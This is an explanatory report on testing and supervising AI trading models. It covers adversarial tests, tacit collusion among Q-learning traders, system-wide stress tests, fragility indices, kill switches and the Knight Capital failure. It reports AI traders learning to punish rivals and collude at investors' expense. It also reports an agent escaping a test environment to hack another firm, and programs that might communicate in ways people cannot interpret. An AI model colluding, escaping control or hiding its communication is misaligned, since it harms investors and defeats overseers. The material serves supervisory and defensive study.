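1. Run the model against opponents that its developers have never seen. These should include a trader that buys ahead of it, a market maker that widens its spread when it detects the model, and a predator that sells ahead of forced sales. A separate team should write them, because developers tend to prepare for the opponents they have already thought of.
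2. Train opponents against the model. Start with only the information that rivals could get from public trades, then add knowledge of the model's design. Record the opponent's profit as training continues. If it is still rising when the computing budget runs out, the model's exploitability is higher than the last figure.
3. Corrupt the data feeds in a closed test environment, using delayed prices, missing data, altered text and false reports. Repeat each test across different stocks and positions, without labelling the false items. Include genuine surprises as well, to see whether the model ignores real news.
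4. Give the same false report to several firms' models at once, in a simulated market where their orders move prices and market makers can withdraw. Include a fund that has to sell and a predator that knows it. Test the failure of a single provider separately, because using many providers limits only that kind of damage, as Kohli's simulation showed.

The last test requires firms to cooperate, or a supervisor who can run their models without revealing them to competitors. Only this test checks the market requirement set out earlier, that prices stay close to value, trading is affordable and forced sales are limited.

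### Reading the results

The share of changed decisions is a poor measure of harm. In the Bitcoin experiment, the agent earned 23.5% without false news and 22.3% against the learning opponent, but 52.7% under another attack that changed fewer decisions. In Na and colleagues' tests, tampering with the risk manager changed 97% of decisions, but the typical change did not affect the portfolio's final value.

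Profit can also hide the risk that false information adds. Wang and Saxena exposed accounts of $10,000 to repeated false good news for two months. The accounts ended with $1,309 more on average than without the false news, mostly because one stock rose strongly, but their largest loss from a peak grew by 7.9 percentage points. An assessor should repeat the tests in rising and falling markets and report the worst losses, the size of the orders and their effect on prices.

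Tests need to measure both how many attacks still succeed against a defence and how much genuine news it blocks. A filter that rejects every surprising headline would pass the false-news test, but it would also leave the fund holding shares in a company that really has collapsed. Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences at the same false-alarm rate.

A model can also pass every test of its own safety and still endanger others. If its profits rise whenever the simulated fund has to sell, the assessor should check whether it is buying cheap assets, which helps the market, or selling ahead of the fund. Hall recommends stress-testing models for such hidden incentives, and repeating the tests because a model's behaviour can change as it learns.

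### The case for leaving it to competition

Competition corrects many errors. McLean told Fortune that when investors trade on a published strategy, they move prices closer to fundamental values. On this view, the shrinking returns benefit everyone except the strategy's users. Rivals who exploit a bad model also take money from it, which leaves it with less to trade. The rebound in April 2013 showed how quickly buyers can correct a false price.

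How well this works depends partly on speed. A model that trades its whole capital ten times a day and loses 1 basis point each time will lose about 22% in a year. Losses of that size would eventually get it switched off, but forced selling can do damage in minutes. Correction also needs traders who have spare cash, know that the price is wrong and expect to profit by buying now. McLean and Pontiff found higher returns in portfolios concentrated in shares that were risky to hold and hard to trade, which suggests that mispricing lasts longer where correcting it costs more. In the bond example, the best-informed trader made money by pushing the price further from its starting point before buying.

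In calm years, competition can also reward models that would fail in a crisis, and it can let one kind of model dominate, the outcome Hall described to MPs. McLean and Pontiff found that after the strategies they studied were published, their returns became more correlated with those of other published strategies. Trading that removes a pricing error can therefore leave more investors holding similar positions, as the quantitative funds were in August 2007.

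## Checking for collusion between learning traders

Two funds that both know a share is underpriced will earn more between them if each buys less of it, because smaller orders raise the price less. If the funds agreed to hold back, they would be a cartel, but when firms hold back without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. Learning programs may be able to collude in this way without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate.

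### Why restraint can last

Suppose a share trades at £100 and two funds learn that it is worth £112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by £1, and each fund pays the final price for all its shares. The true value becomes public at the end of the round.

| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | £106 | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | £107 | £20,000 | £15,000 |
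| 3,000 | 4,000 | £107 | £15,000 | £20,000 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | £108 | £16,000 | £16,000 |

In a single round, each fund earns more by buying 4,000 whatever the other does, so both end up with £16,000. Repeated rounds can make it worthwhile to buy less. Suppose each fund buys 3,000 for as long as the other does, but responds to a larger order by buying 4,000 for two rounds. A fund that places the larger order gains £2,000 at once, then loses £2,000 in each of the next two rounds. If it values each round at 95% of the one before, the punishment costs it about £3,700, so it does better to keep buying 3,000. A single round of punishment would cost only £1,900, slightly less than the £2,000 gain.

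The funds cannot see each other's orders, but they can infer them from the price. If the price is £107 instead of £106, B can conclude that A bought more, unless other people's random orders moved the price. If B punishes whenever the price exceeds £106.50, and random orders move the price with a standard deviation of 10 pence, B will almost never be wrong. If the standard deviation is £5, the price exceeds the threshold 46% of the time when both funds hold back and 54% of the time when one does not. Buying more then raises the chance of punishment by only eight percentage points, an expected cost of about £300, which is too small to deter either fund.

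### A market of Q-learning traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning programs find this restraint by themselves. Their market extends a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each round, participants trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. There are four kinds of participant:

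- Informed traders know exactly what the asset is worth. The main experiments have two of them.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the current round. They buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, as some chart-following retail investors do.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and random orders, and sets a price that keeps its own stock small and stays close to the asset's value.

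The price equals the long-run average value plus λ times the total of informed and random orders, where λ is the price impact of one unit. If the asset is worth d more than average and there are I informed traders, the two benchmark orders for each trader are

competitive order = d / ((I + 1) λ)

cartel order = d / (2 I λ)

With two traders, a d of £12 and an impact of £1 per 1,000 shares, these give the 4,000 and 3,000 in the payoff table.

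Dou and colleagues then replaced the informed traders with Q-learning programs. Each program saw the current value, the last round's value and the last round's price, and chose among 15 order sizes that ran from slightly below the cartel level to slightly above the competitive one. Random experiments became rarer as training went on. The researchers ran 1,000 separate sessions of each experiment, and let every session continue until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. They scored the outcome as

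Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 a perfect cartel.

### Punishment learned from prices

With little random trading and many information-insensitive investors, the average score was about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10% more than competitive traders would. A perfect cartel of two earns 12.5% more than two competitors in this model, so 10% is close to the maximum.

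The payoff table helps explain how the programs learned this behaviour. Early in training, opponents order at random. Against a random opponent, an order of 4,000 earns £18,000 on average, compared with £16,500 for an order of 3,000, so both programs come to favour large orders. When both place large orders, each earns only £16,000, and their estimates of what large orders are worth gradually fall. Through occasional experiments, the programs then find that small orders earn more in rounds that follow a moderate price move. Two small orders produce another moderate price move, so both programs keep placing small orders. After a large price move, a large order is still the best choice, because the other program is also about to place one. This response works like a threat of punishment, although neither program has reasoned about its rival.

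Dou and colleagues checked this explanation in three ways. First, they forced one trained program to trade more aggressively for a single round. Its profit rose and its rival's fell, but in the next round both traded aggressively and lost money. Second, they disturbed the price with unexpected random orders. The programs did not react to a disturbance of 0.25% of their usual order size, but reacted about equally strongly to disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, as would be expected if punishment began above a threshold. The reaction was much weaker a round later. Third, they trained programs without access to the last price, and the extra profit disappeared.

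### Shared timidity

Heavy random trading makes the price useless for monitoring, yet the programs still earned more than competitors would. The reason is a version of the hot stove effect seen earlier in the simulated fund. If noise traders push the price up by a further £10 in the payoff example, two funds that each bought 4,000 shares lose £24,000 apiece, while two that each bought 3,000 lose £12,000 apiece. After such a loss, a program stops placing large orders and so never corrects its low estimate of their value. The effect of a lucky gain does not last, because the program keeps repeating the order until its estimate comes back down. Bad luck causes bigger losses on large orders, so all the programs tend to abandon them, and each benefits from the others' smaller orders.

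| Market | What keeps orders small | After one trader is forced to trade more |
|---|---|---|
| Little random trading, many information-insensitive investors | Learned punishment | Both trade aggressively in the next round |
| Heavy random trading, many such investors | Learning bias | The other trader does not react |
| Few such investors, any amount of random trading | Learning bias | The other trader does not react |

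The result in the last row arises because a market maker with few such investors to trade with focuses on pricing accurately and looks for information in informed traders' orders. The informed traders place cautious orders to protect their information, so random trading mostly determines the price.

In markets with many information-insensitive investors, increasing the amount of random trading first weakens collusion sustained by punishment and then strengthens collusion caused by learning bias. Collusion is therefore lowest at intermediate levels of random trading, and a supervisor who tested only at those levels would underestimate collusion at other levels.

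### Good results for each firm, worse prices for everyone

In the low-noise market, each program earned about 54 units a round, compared with about 49 under full competition and 55 in a cartel, according to the model's formulas. Nearly all of this profit came from the information-insensitive investors, who together lost about 108 units. With heavy random trading, each program again earned about 54 units, but part of that came from noise traders.

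Under both mechanisms, more collusion went with lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors. Dou and colleagues measure liquidity by how little an extra random order adds to the market maker's stock, and informativeness by how much informed orders vary compared with random ones. In the payoff example, a score of 0.75 corresponds to each fund buying 3,500 shares. Each fund earns £17,500, which is 9% above the competitive profit, but the price is £5 below the asset's value instead of £4, a 25% larger error. Informativeness falls by 23%.

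A validator at either firm would see a program that makes steady profits, places modest orders and moves the price less than expected. A backtest would not show what the profit would have been under competition. Testing slightly different strategies would not expose the problem in the low-noise market, since Dou and colleagues found that small changes did not improve a program's profit while its rival's strategy stayed the same. Such a test would help in the noisy market, where a larger order earns more and the rival does not retaliate. A firm that found this gain would have a commercial reason to take it, so competition may undo collusion by bias more easily than the other kind.

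### The deviation test

The same experiments can test real trading programs if an assessor can run several of the programs together in a closed environment.

1. Calculate the competitive and cartel profits for the simulated market, then let the programs trade and compute the score.
2. Freeze the programs and force one to trade more for a single round. Repeat the run without the change but with the same random orders, so that any difference comes from the deviation. The deviator's profit should rise and its rivals' should fall. If deviating does not pay, the traders are not holding back in the sense that matters here.
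3. Compare the rivals' next few orders in the two runs. Larger orders that soon return to normal suggest punishment, while no reaction points to a shared bias.
4. Hide past prices and retrain. Collusion that depends on punishment should disappear.
5. Vary the amount of random trading, the number of traders, the learning rules and the weight on future profit. Punishment should weaken when the programs care less about the future, whereas a learning bias should hardly change.

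The main difficulty is setting the competitive benchmark. In the payoff example, two funds whose risk limits stop them from buying more than 3,000 shares would score a perfect 1 without colluding. The assessor should therefore remove such limits, or include them in the benchmark, before interpreting the score. Reactions to shared news can also look like punishment. If a volatile day leads every fund to trade more the next morning, an observer with only market data might conclude that they were retaliating. The paired runs in the second step rule this out, but they are possible only in a simulation.

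Programs that have learned nothing can also score highly. Two programs choosing at random from a range like the one Dou and colleagues allowed would score about 0.7 in the payoff example, because their average order would fall midway between the two benchmarks. The score of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence on its own. The convincing evidence is that the score fell to zero without past prices and that the programs retaliated. The case for collusion by bias lacks this evidence and depends more on the profits. In an extreme case with even heavier random trading, each program earned about 54.5 units, against about 53 for random choice and 55 for a cartel. This is consistent with a real tendency towards small orders, but the margin over random choice is narrow. Assessors should report the random-choice score next to the real one and allow a much wider range of orders.

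### How far the result carries over

Training took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round a second during New York trading hours, that is between about 3 and 8,500 years, and real markets change much faster. Programs are therefore unlikely to learn this behaviour by trading live. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them, where they can run billions of rounds. That answers the objection about time, but the study's programs learned together, while rival firms train theirs separately. Two programs that each learned to cooperate with a training partner may not cooperate when first paired with each other. An assessor can test this by pairing programs from different training runs.

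The traders were also all Q-learners. They colluded across a broad range of learning rates and experimentation schedules, but a market that mixes Q-learners with forecasters, LLMs and people could behave differently, as could a market that newcomers can enter. A newcomer that places large orders would profit from the others' cautious trading, much as rivals exploit any other predictable strategy, or would provoke the punishment that restores competition.

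Most experiments had two informed traders. When Dou and colleagues raised the number to nine, collusion weakened and prices improved, although in the low-noise market collusion began to decline only at four traders. This makes collusion less likely in a heavily traded share than in a market with a few specialist firms. But collusion with a low score can still be harmful. By the benchmark formulas, a cartel of nine would earn 2.8 times the competitive profit, so a score of 0.1 would mean 18% more profit than under competition.

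Nobody has proved that trading programs learned to collude in a live securities market. This is only mildly reassuring, because the programs leave no messages to find and outsiders rarely know how much profit traders would earn under competition. There is evidence of collusion among human traders. Dou and colleagues cite 1994 research on Nasdaq market makers who avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Reinforcement learning is also in limited use in markets, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on it.

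There is less evidence on LLM traders. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) concerns firms that set product prices and can usually see their rivals' prices, so its results do not transfer easily to anonymous trading. LLMs have been trained on text about cartels and price wars, so they might not need millions of rounds to start punishing a rival, as Q-learners do. GPT-4 did so in the prisoner's dilemma after a single betrayal. LLMs also write out some of their reasoning, which an assessor can examine, though it may not reflect what drives their orders. The forced-deviation test works equally well on LLMs because it relies only on their trades.

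### Official warnings and the problem of intent

Hall drew on an earlier version of this research in the May 2024 speech on AI and financial stability. Hall argued that a program that learns to model rivals with similar incentives will tend to cooperate until something triggers it to stop, because this maximises its reward. Hall also worried that programs could develop ways of communicating that people cannot interpret, or shape what their rivals learn. Hall saw no such risk in markets at the time, but Jakubowski reported that Hall raised collusion again in November 2026. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reported that later that month Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, listed collusion and market manipulation among the risks to guard against. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported that Barr added that traders did not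 yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading.

Hall proposed training trading programs to follow the regulators' rule book, then testing whether they comply for its own sake or only to avoid getting caught. This would help with conduct that the rules clearly forbid. Tacit collusion is harder to address this way because the rules mostly target agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers collusion in financial markets, but according to Dou and colleagues, enforcement concentrates on explicit communication or evidence of shared intent. Two programs that separately learned to place small orders provide neither. A regulator also could not simply forbid programs to react to past prices, because much ordinary trading does the same.

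Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word collusion because it means having a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues themselves say the programs lack. The objection is strongest for the learning bias, where no trader responds to any other, and Dou and colleagues accept that some earlier researchers would not call it collusion. They instead define collusion as behaviour in which traders earn more than they would under competition and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Investors receive the same worse prices under either definition, but the definition a court chooses determines whether anyone has broken the law.

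A firm's responsibility may be easier to establish than an agreement to collude. Hall notes that regulators already apply conduct requirements to trading managers, whatever software they use. A firm that ran the deviation test, saw its program punish a rival and deployed it anyway would find it hard to argue that the outcome was unforeseen. Dou and colleagues warn that changing a program to limit its memory or complexity may prevent it from learning to punish rivals, but can also strengthen the bias against large orders.

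## Running system-wide stress tests and monitoring models in use

The tests described so far put trading programs in an artificial market. Supervisors also need to know what would happen in the real one, given the positions, debts and models that firms have today. To find out, they usually run stress tests, in which firms calculate how they would cope with a severe but plausible shock.

### What a firm-by-firm test leaves out

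In a conventional stress test, the supervisor fixes a path for share prices, interest rates and other variables, and each bank calculates its losses along that path. A bank passes if it has enough capital left at the end. Suppose the scenario has corporate bonds falling 5%, and each of ten funds passes because it reports that it could meet its margin calls by selling £200 million of them. The scenario fixes the fall at 5% whatever the funds do, so nobody calculates how their combined sales of £2 billion would affect the price.

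The method also misses failures in a model that many firms share, because the scenario starts with a change in prices and a faulty model can do damage before prices move. A fund that has to report its loss after a 10% fall in share prices does not have to disclose that its model would sell in response to a garbled news report, or that 40 other funds use the same model.

Central banks' models of the financial system can trace a loss from one sector to another, but the Bank of England (2024) acknowledges that they have difficulty capturing how firms behave under stress.

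### The Bank of England's exercise

The Bank designed its first system-wide exploratory scenario to combine the two approaches. The Bank asked roughly 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, how they would respond to a geopolitical shock lasting ten business days, and gave them daily paths for around 40 market variables. In the scenario, yields on gilts (UK government bonds) rose by 115 basis points, the extra yield on sterling corporate bonds rose by 130 basis points, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted.

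In the first round, non-bank firms reported their losses and planned trades day by day, and banks reported how much they would lend and buy. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to cover firms that had not taken part, and compared what firms expected of one another. The results suggested a deeper fall in corporate bond prices, so in the second round the Bank increased the shock to those bonds, worsened borrowing conditions, and asked firms what they would change.

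The main finding was that firms' combined actions amplified the shock, even though many were prudent for the individual firm. Many investors expected to borrow more through repo, which is short-term lending secured on bonds. Banks were willing to renew almost all existing loans, but would increase lending to fewer than a fifth of the participating non-bank entities.

Corporate bonds came under the most pressure. Pension schemes had to add money to the leveraged funds they use to hedge their pension promises, and many raised it by withdrawing from bond funds. Those withdrawals forced corporate bond funds to sell about £7 billion of assets, perhaps half of them in sterling markets, while other investors were selling too. Banks would hold only about £4 billion of sterling corporate bonds, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. The Bank of England concluded that the market could "jump to illiquidity",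 where prices would have to fall rapidly before enough buyers appeared.

The results depend on firms' positions on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were then net lenders in the gilt repo market, but they became large borrowers during 2024. Firms' answers also describe what they thought they would do. The work took 17 months from launch to final report. A second exercise, launched in December 2025, covers private markets, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page.

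Neither exercise focuses on AI. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the FCA in January 2026 to run AI-specific stress tests. Project Logos may help with the method, but it uses simulated asset managers, so it would not show what real firms would sell.

### Adding AI models to the exercise

A supervisor could adapt the Bank's design by starting with a faulty signal instead of a fall in prices.

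1. Use the dependency inventory to find an input that many models share, and corrupt it.
2. Have each firm run its current models in a closed copy of its trading system, with that day's positions and risk limits. The firm runs them once with the correct input and once with the corrupted one, repeats both runs if the model's answers vary, and reports the difference in planned trades.
3. Add up the purchases and sales of each asset, and scale the total to allow for missing firms.
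4. Estimate the price change from net sales and from how much market makers would buy.
5. Send the new prices to the firms and have them run their models again. Repeat until further rounds add little.

Suppose a false report of an interest rate rise reaches five firms that trade the same group of shares. Daily trading in those shares totals £4 billion, and their daily volatility is 2%.

| Firm | Planned trade after the false report | Further trade once the price is 1% lower |
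|---|---|---|
| A | sells £500m | sells £130m |
| B | sells £350m | none |
| C | sells £250m | none |
| D | buys £100m | buys £50m |
| E | none | sells £360m |
| Net sales | £1,000m | £440m |

Net sales in the first round are £1,000 million. With Y set to 1, the square-root law gives a price fall of 2% × √(1,000/4,000), or 1%. Firm A would have predicted a fall of 0.7%, because its calculation covers only its own order.

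The supervisor then sends the lower price to the firms. Firm E's model had correctly ignored the report, but E holds £4 billion of the shares with leverage of ten. It loses £40 million and has to sell nine times that amount, making it the largest seller in the second round. Total net sales reach £1,440 million, and the price fall grows to 2% × √(1,440/4,000), or 1.2%. In a third round, E would lose only about £7 million more and sell about £65 million, so the losses and forced sales are shrinking.

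The liquidity estimate is the least certain. If market makers withdraw and volatility doubles to 4%, the first fall is 2% and E has to sell £720 million. The supervisor should therefore run the test with a range of estimates and include market makers among the participants. It should also let the fastest firms trade first in some runs.

Models can repeat a test in hours, whereas the Bank's participants needed months. A supervisor could therefore try many shocks and rerun the important ones after a provider updates its model. Firms should also report when staff would override a model, since the model's planned trades might then never reach the market.

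### Meng and Chen's multiplier

Meng and Chen (2026) propose a similar test in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, which shares its title with the work of the ESRB's advisers. Their model links three channels:

- Algorithmic herding, where AI investors' estimates of an asset's value contain the same error.
- Performative prediction, where a wrong price changes the value itself, for example by making it more expensive for a company to borrow. The models then retrain on data that include the effects of their own mistakes.
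- Cognitive dependency, where staff who rely on AI lose the skill to judge for themselves, which makes it harder for a firm to stop using it.

The first two enter the central formula directly:

r = φ · ρ · β / λ′

multiplier = 1 / (1 − r)

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is the fraction of a pricing error that passes into the asset's value in the next period, and λ′ is price impact. The multiplier is the average pricing error in the worst cases divided by what it would be if nobody used AI, so a multiplier of 1.18 means those errors are 18% larger. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for feedback gain, but the feedback runs through the asset's value instead of through forced sales.

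Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives a multiplier of 1.18 to 1.54.

Each estimate depends on a substantial assumption. The figure for φ comes from the growing similarity of US managers' portfolios in their quarterly filings, not from a count of AI users. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in the following six years. Index investing and the growth of a few very large technology companies could also have caused this rise. Meng and Chen use statistical controls to separate these explanations, but describe their causal evidence as suggestive.

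Meng and Chen estimate ρ from the finding that returns differed 36% less within pairs of AI-using institutions than within other pairs. This works only if the private part of the error is about equally large for AI and human investors. They estimate β from how long gaps between prices and values based on analysts' forecasts last. They accept that such gaps can also last because investors learn slowly, and consider β the least directly identified of the three parameters.

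Price impact, λ′, is a further problem. The three estimates multiply to 0.118, so the stated range for r requires a λ′ between about 0.34 and 0.78. Meng and Chen describe r as depending on three estimable parameters and do not list an estimate of λ′ among them. Their finding that risk accelerates as adoption grows depends on this term. They also treat a fall in λ′ as a loss of market depth, although lower price impact normally means a deeper market and made a market safer in the earlier feedback calculations.

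The paper offers little evidence from actual crashes. Its intraday trading figures for events from 2010 to 2024 come from the model, because Meng and Chen did not have the market data.

The proposed Macroprudential AI Stress Test would combine an extreme error in the shared signal, measurements of how similar firms' models are, and scenarios with second-round effects. It would also include capital surcharges for highly correlated models. Between tests, supervisors would track an AI Monoculture Index, equal to φ · ρ · β, which is 0.118 on current estimates. That value is compatible with any multiplier from 1.18 to 1.54, depending on λ′. The index also falls to zero when mispricing has no effect on an asset's value, even if every fund is highly leveraged and would sell after the same loss. The proposed test is more useful than the index because it would measure firms' reactions directly.

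### Kohli's fragility index

A full stress test describes one date, and positions can change within weeks. For monitoring between tests, Kohli proposes an index that needs only totals and public prices:

index = 10,000 · Y · σ · √F / (1 − κ)

F is the standard deviation of the AI agents' total daily net trading, as a fraction of market volume. Y and σ are the price-impact constant and daily volatility from the square-root law. The feedback term κ is an estimate of how far prices move with the agents' trading that day, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly the agents trade in response to the previous day's return.

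With F at 4%, volatility at 1.2%, Y at 1 and no feedback, the index is 10,000 × 0.012 × 0.2, or 24. If F quadruples to 16%, the index doubles to 48. Raising κ to 0.06 while keeping F at 4% would increase the index only from 24 to 25.5. Kohli regresses tail liquidation on the index to produce a forecast in basis points.

Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen settings, such as the number of providers, the selling rules and the agents' share of the market. Each economy ran for five years. Kohli computed the index from the first half of each run and used it to forecast tail liquidation in the second. Kohli fitted the regression on 160 economies and scored it on the other 80 using R², the share of the variation that the forecast explains. A negative R² means that guessing the average would have done better.

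| Measure | R² on the 80 economies |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without the feedback term | 0.56 |
| Variability of agents' trading alone | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation between agents' views | 0.12 |
| Provider concentration | −0.01 |

The forecasts missed by 39 basis points on average, and the typical outcome was 87 basis points. Removing the feedback term made no difference because square-root impact kept feedback weak in these economies. Kohli expects the term to matter when feedback is close to the point of runaway selling, but the test provides no evidence of that.

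The comparison favours the index, since its formula contains the same impact law that the simulator uses to generate prices. The test also compares economies whose settings stay fixed for five years, so it shows that the index can rank markets by risk but not that it would rise in time as one market became more dangerous. A rule that sells only after a 15% loss does not show up in trading data until prices have fallen that far. Nobody has tested the index on a real market, because data on AI agents' trading do not yet exist at scale.

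In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that monitoring can do little about the risk a shared model creates, and that only limiting dependence on any one model beforehand can reduce it. Their proof assumes that the harmful action is irreversible and that no review can intercept it. These assumptions fit a burst of orders that takes seconds better than selling that builds up over several days, which a supervisor could notice and firms could stop. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and leave calibration to market data as an open problem.

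### Pooling totals without revealing trades

Calculating F requires adding up trades across rival firms, which secure aggregation allows without any firm disclosing its own figure. Suppose platform A's clients sell a net £30 million, B's sell a net £50 million and C's buy a net £10 million. Each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one platform adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own.

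| Platform | True net sales | Masks shared with the other two | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | +400, +250 | 680 |
| B | 50 | −400, +120 | −230 |
| C | −10 | −250, −120 | −380 |
| Total | 70 | 0 | 70 |

A single reported figure reveals nothing, but the masks cancel when the figures are added, so the total is correct. Kohli's protocol also uses differential privacy, adding random noise to the total so that nobody can tell whether a particular client's trades are included.

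The same method can measure how alike the clients' trading is. Each platform rescales every client's daily trade to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If S is the sum over N clients, then

effective number of independent clients = N² / average of S²

With a million clients trading independently, S is typically around 1,000 in either direction. If they all trade identically, it is around a million. Noise large enough to hide one client is tiny compared with either figure. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the typical error in the effective number was only 0.2%.

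The method suits wealth platforms with many small clients better than a market with a few large funds. Noise that could hide one fund's £500 million order would also hide much of what the supervisor wants to see. In a small group, firms that share their figures with each other can subtract them from the total and work out what the others did. Kohli's analysis also assumes that everyone implements the protocol correctly, and the masks would make a false report hard to detect. A supervisor with the legal power to demand trade data can avoid these problems, so pooling is most useful for firms it cannot compel.

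### What supervisors can see today

In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, listed market correlations as one of the main vulnerabilities related to AI and called for better monitoring. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) examined what information authorities were collecting. Its survey received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

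Most of them collected data on AI adoption, usually through surveys of firms, but only a few had data on AI-related market correlations. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Definitions also differed. Some firms that modify a bought-in model report it as a third-party model and others report it as their own, which makes it harder to count how many firms share a provider.

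The Financial Stability Board noted that direct indicators, such as measures of how AI models interact or results from stress tests, were not available. It suggested substitutes, including the number of institutions using each major model, how much autonomy firms give their models, and statistical links between AI adoption and volatility. It found little evidence so far that AI-driven correlation affects market outcomes, but cited a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, return variance and bid-ask spreads.

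The most important missing data for a stress test are the rules that would make each firm sell, along with its leverage and positions. A supervisor cannot infer these from calm markets, and an inventory limited to AI systems would not include them. In the five-firm example, E's leverage caused the second wave of selling even though E's model worked correctly.

Totals of AI agents' trading come next, at least daily and preferably by the minute. Firms could pool these totals for Kohli's index without disclosing individual orders. But to trace a burst of selling to a particular model, a supervisor would need order records that identify the model behind each trade. Records of how different firms' models respond to the same input come third, and firms could produce them in shadow mode.

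Market depth under stress is also missing from routine data, but the Bank estimated it in its exercise by asking banks how many bonds they would be willing to hold. Supervisors could ask trading firms for their selling rules in the same way, without waiting for a common definition of AI.

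## Choosing limits, halts and other safeguards

A safeguard that protects one firm can harm the market. A loss limit that stops a fund from buying more doesn't harm anyone else, but one that makes the fund sell everything works like the selling rules of 1987. Rival funds may well have set their limits at the same level, in which case they would all sell at once.

### Controls inside the firm

The caps on positions, losses and order rates described earlier help only if the firm checks each order against them and can block it before it is sent. The same check can reject orders that are too large or too far from the current price. A loss limit is safer for the market if it only stops new trades and leaves a person who can see the available liquidity to decide whether to close the existing position.

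Staged release limits the harm a new model version can do. The firm first runs the model in shadow mode, then lets it handle perhaps 1% of normal trading, and raises the share if the results match expectations. This catches software faults, but not problems caused by the model's own price impact, which is tiny at 1%.

The firm also needs a model or rule to switch back to. In its June 2026 consultation on AI adoption, the FSB describes a large bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business, found that it did not consistently beat the existing non-AI model, and kept the old one. A bank in that position has a fallback that its staff understand and use every day. If many firms fall back on the same simple rule, such as a standard volatility target, the switch could make them trade alike.

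The last control is the kill switch, which the FSB describes as anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from the AI system to people. A firm has to decide in advance what the switch does with open positions and orders already in the market. The switch should also sit somewhere the agent can't access, such as the broker's connection to the exchange. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

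### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its failure is the best-documented case of a trading system that nobody could stop in time, though it had nothing to do with AI. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August, and reused the on-off flag that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July it installed the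 new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

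After the opening, seven servers worked properly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter was no longer there to stop it. Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of $3.15 billion in other stocks, and lost over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. A market-wide halt would probably not have helped, because the effects of the purchases and short sales on the index nearly cancelled out, as they did in August 2007.

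The SEC's order does not show how the positions grew over the 45 minutes. At a steady rate, they would have grown by about $148 million a minute, which gives a rough idea of when each control would have worked. The $200 million limit and the five-minute response are hypothetical.

| Control | When it would have acted | Unwanted positions by then |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting Power Peg after moving the counter | 2005 | none |
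| A second technician checking all eight servers | before 1 August 2012 | none |
| Treating the error emails as an alarm | from 8:01 a.m. | none |
| Comparing orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it | within seconds of 9:30 | very small |
| Automatic stop at a firm-wide limit of $200 million | about 9:31 | $200 million |
| Staff with authority to disconnect, deciding in five minutes | 9:35 | about $740 million |
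| What happened | about 10:15 | $6.65 billion |

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average rate the positions grew, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no alerts and ran late when trading was heavy.

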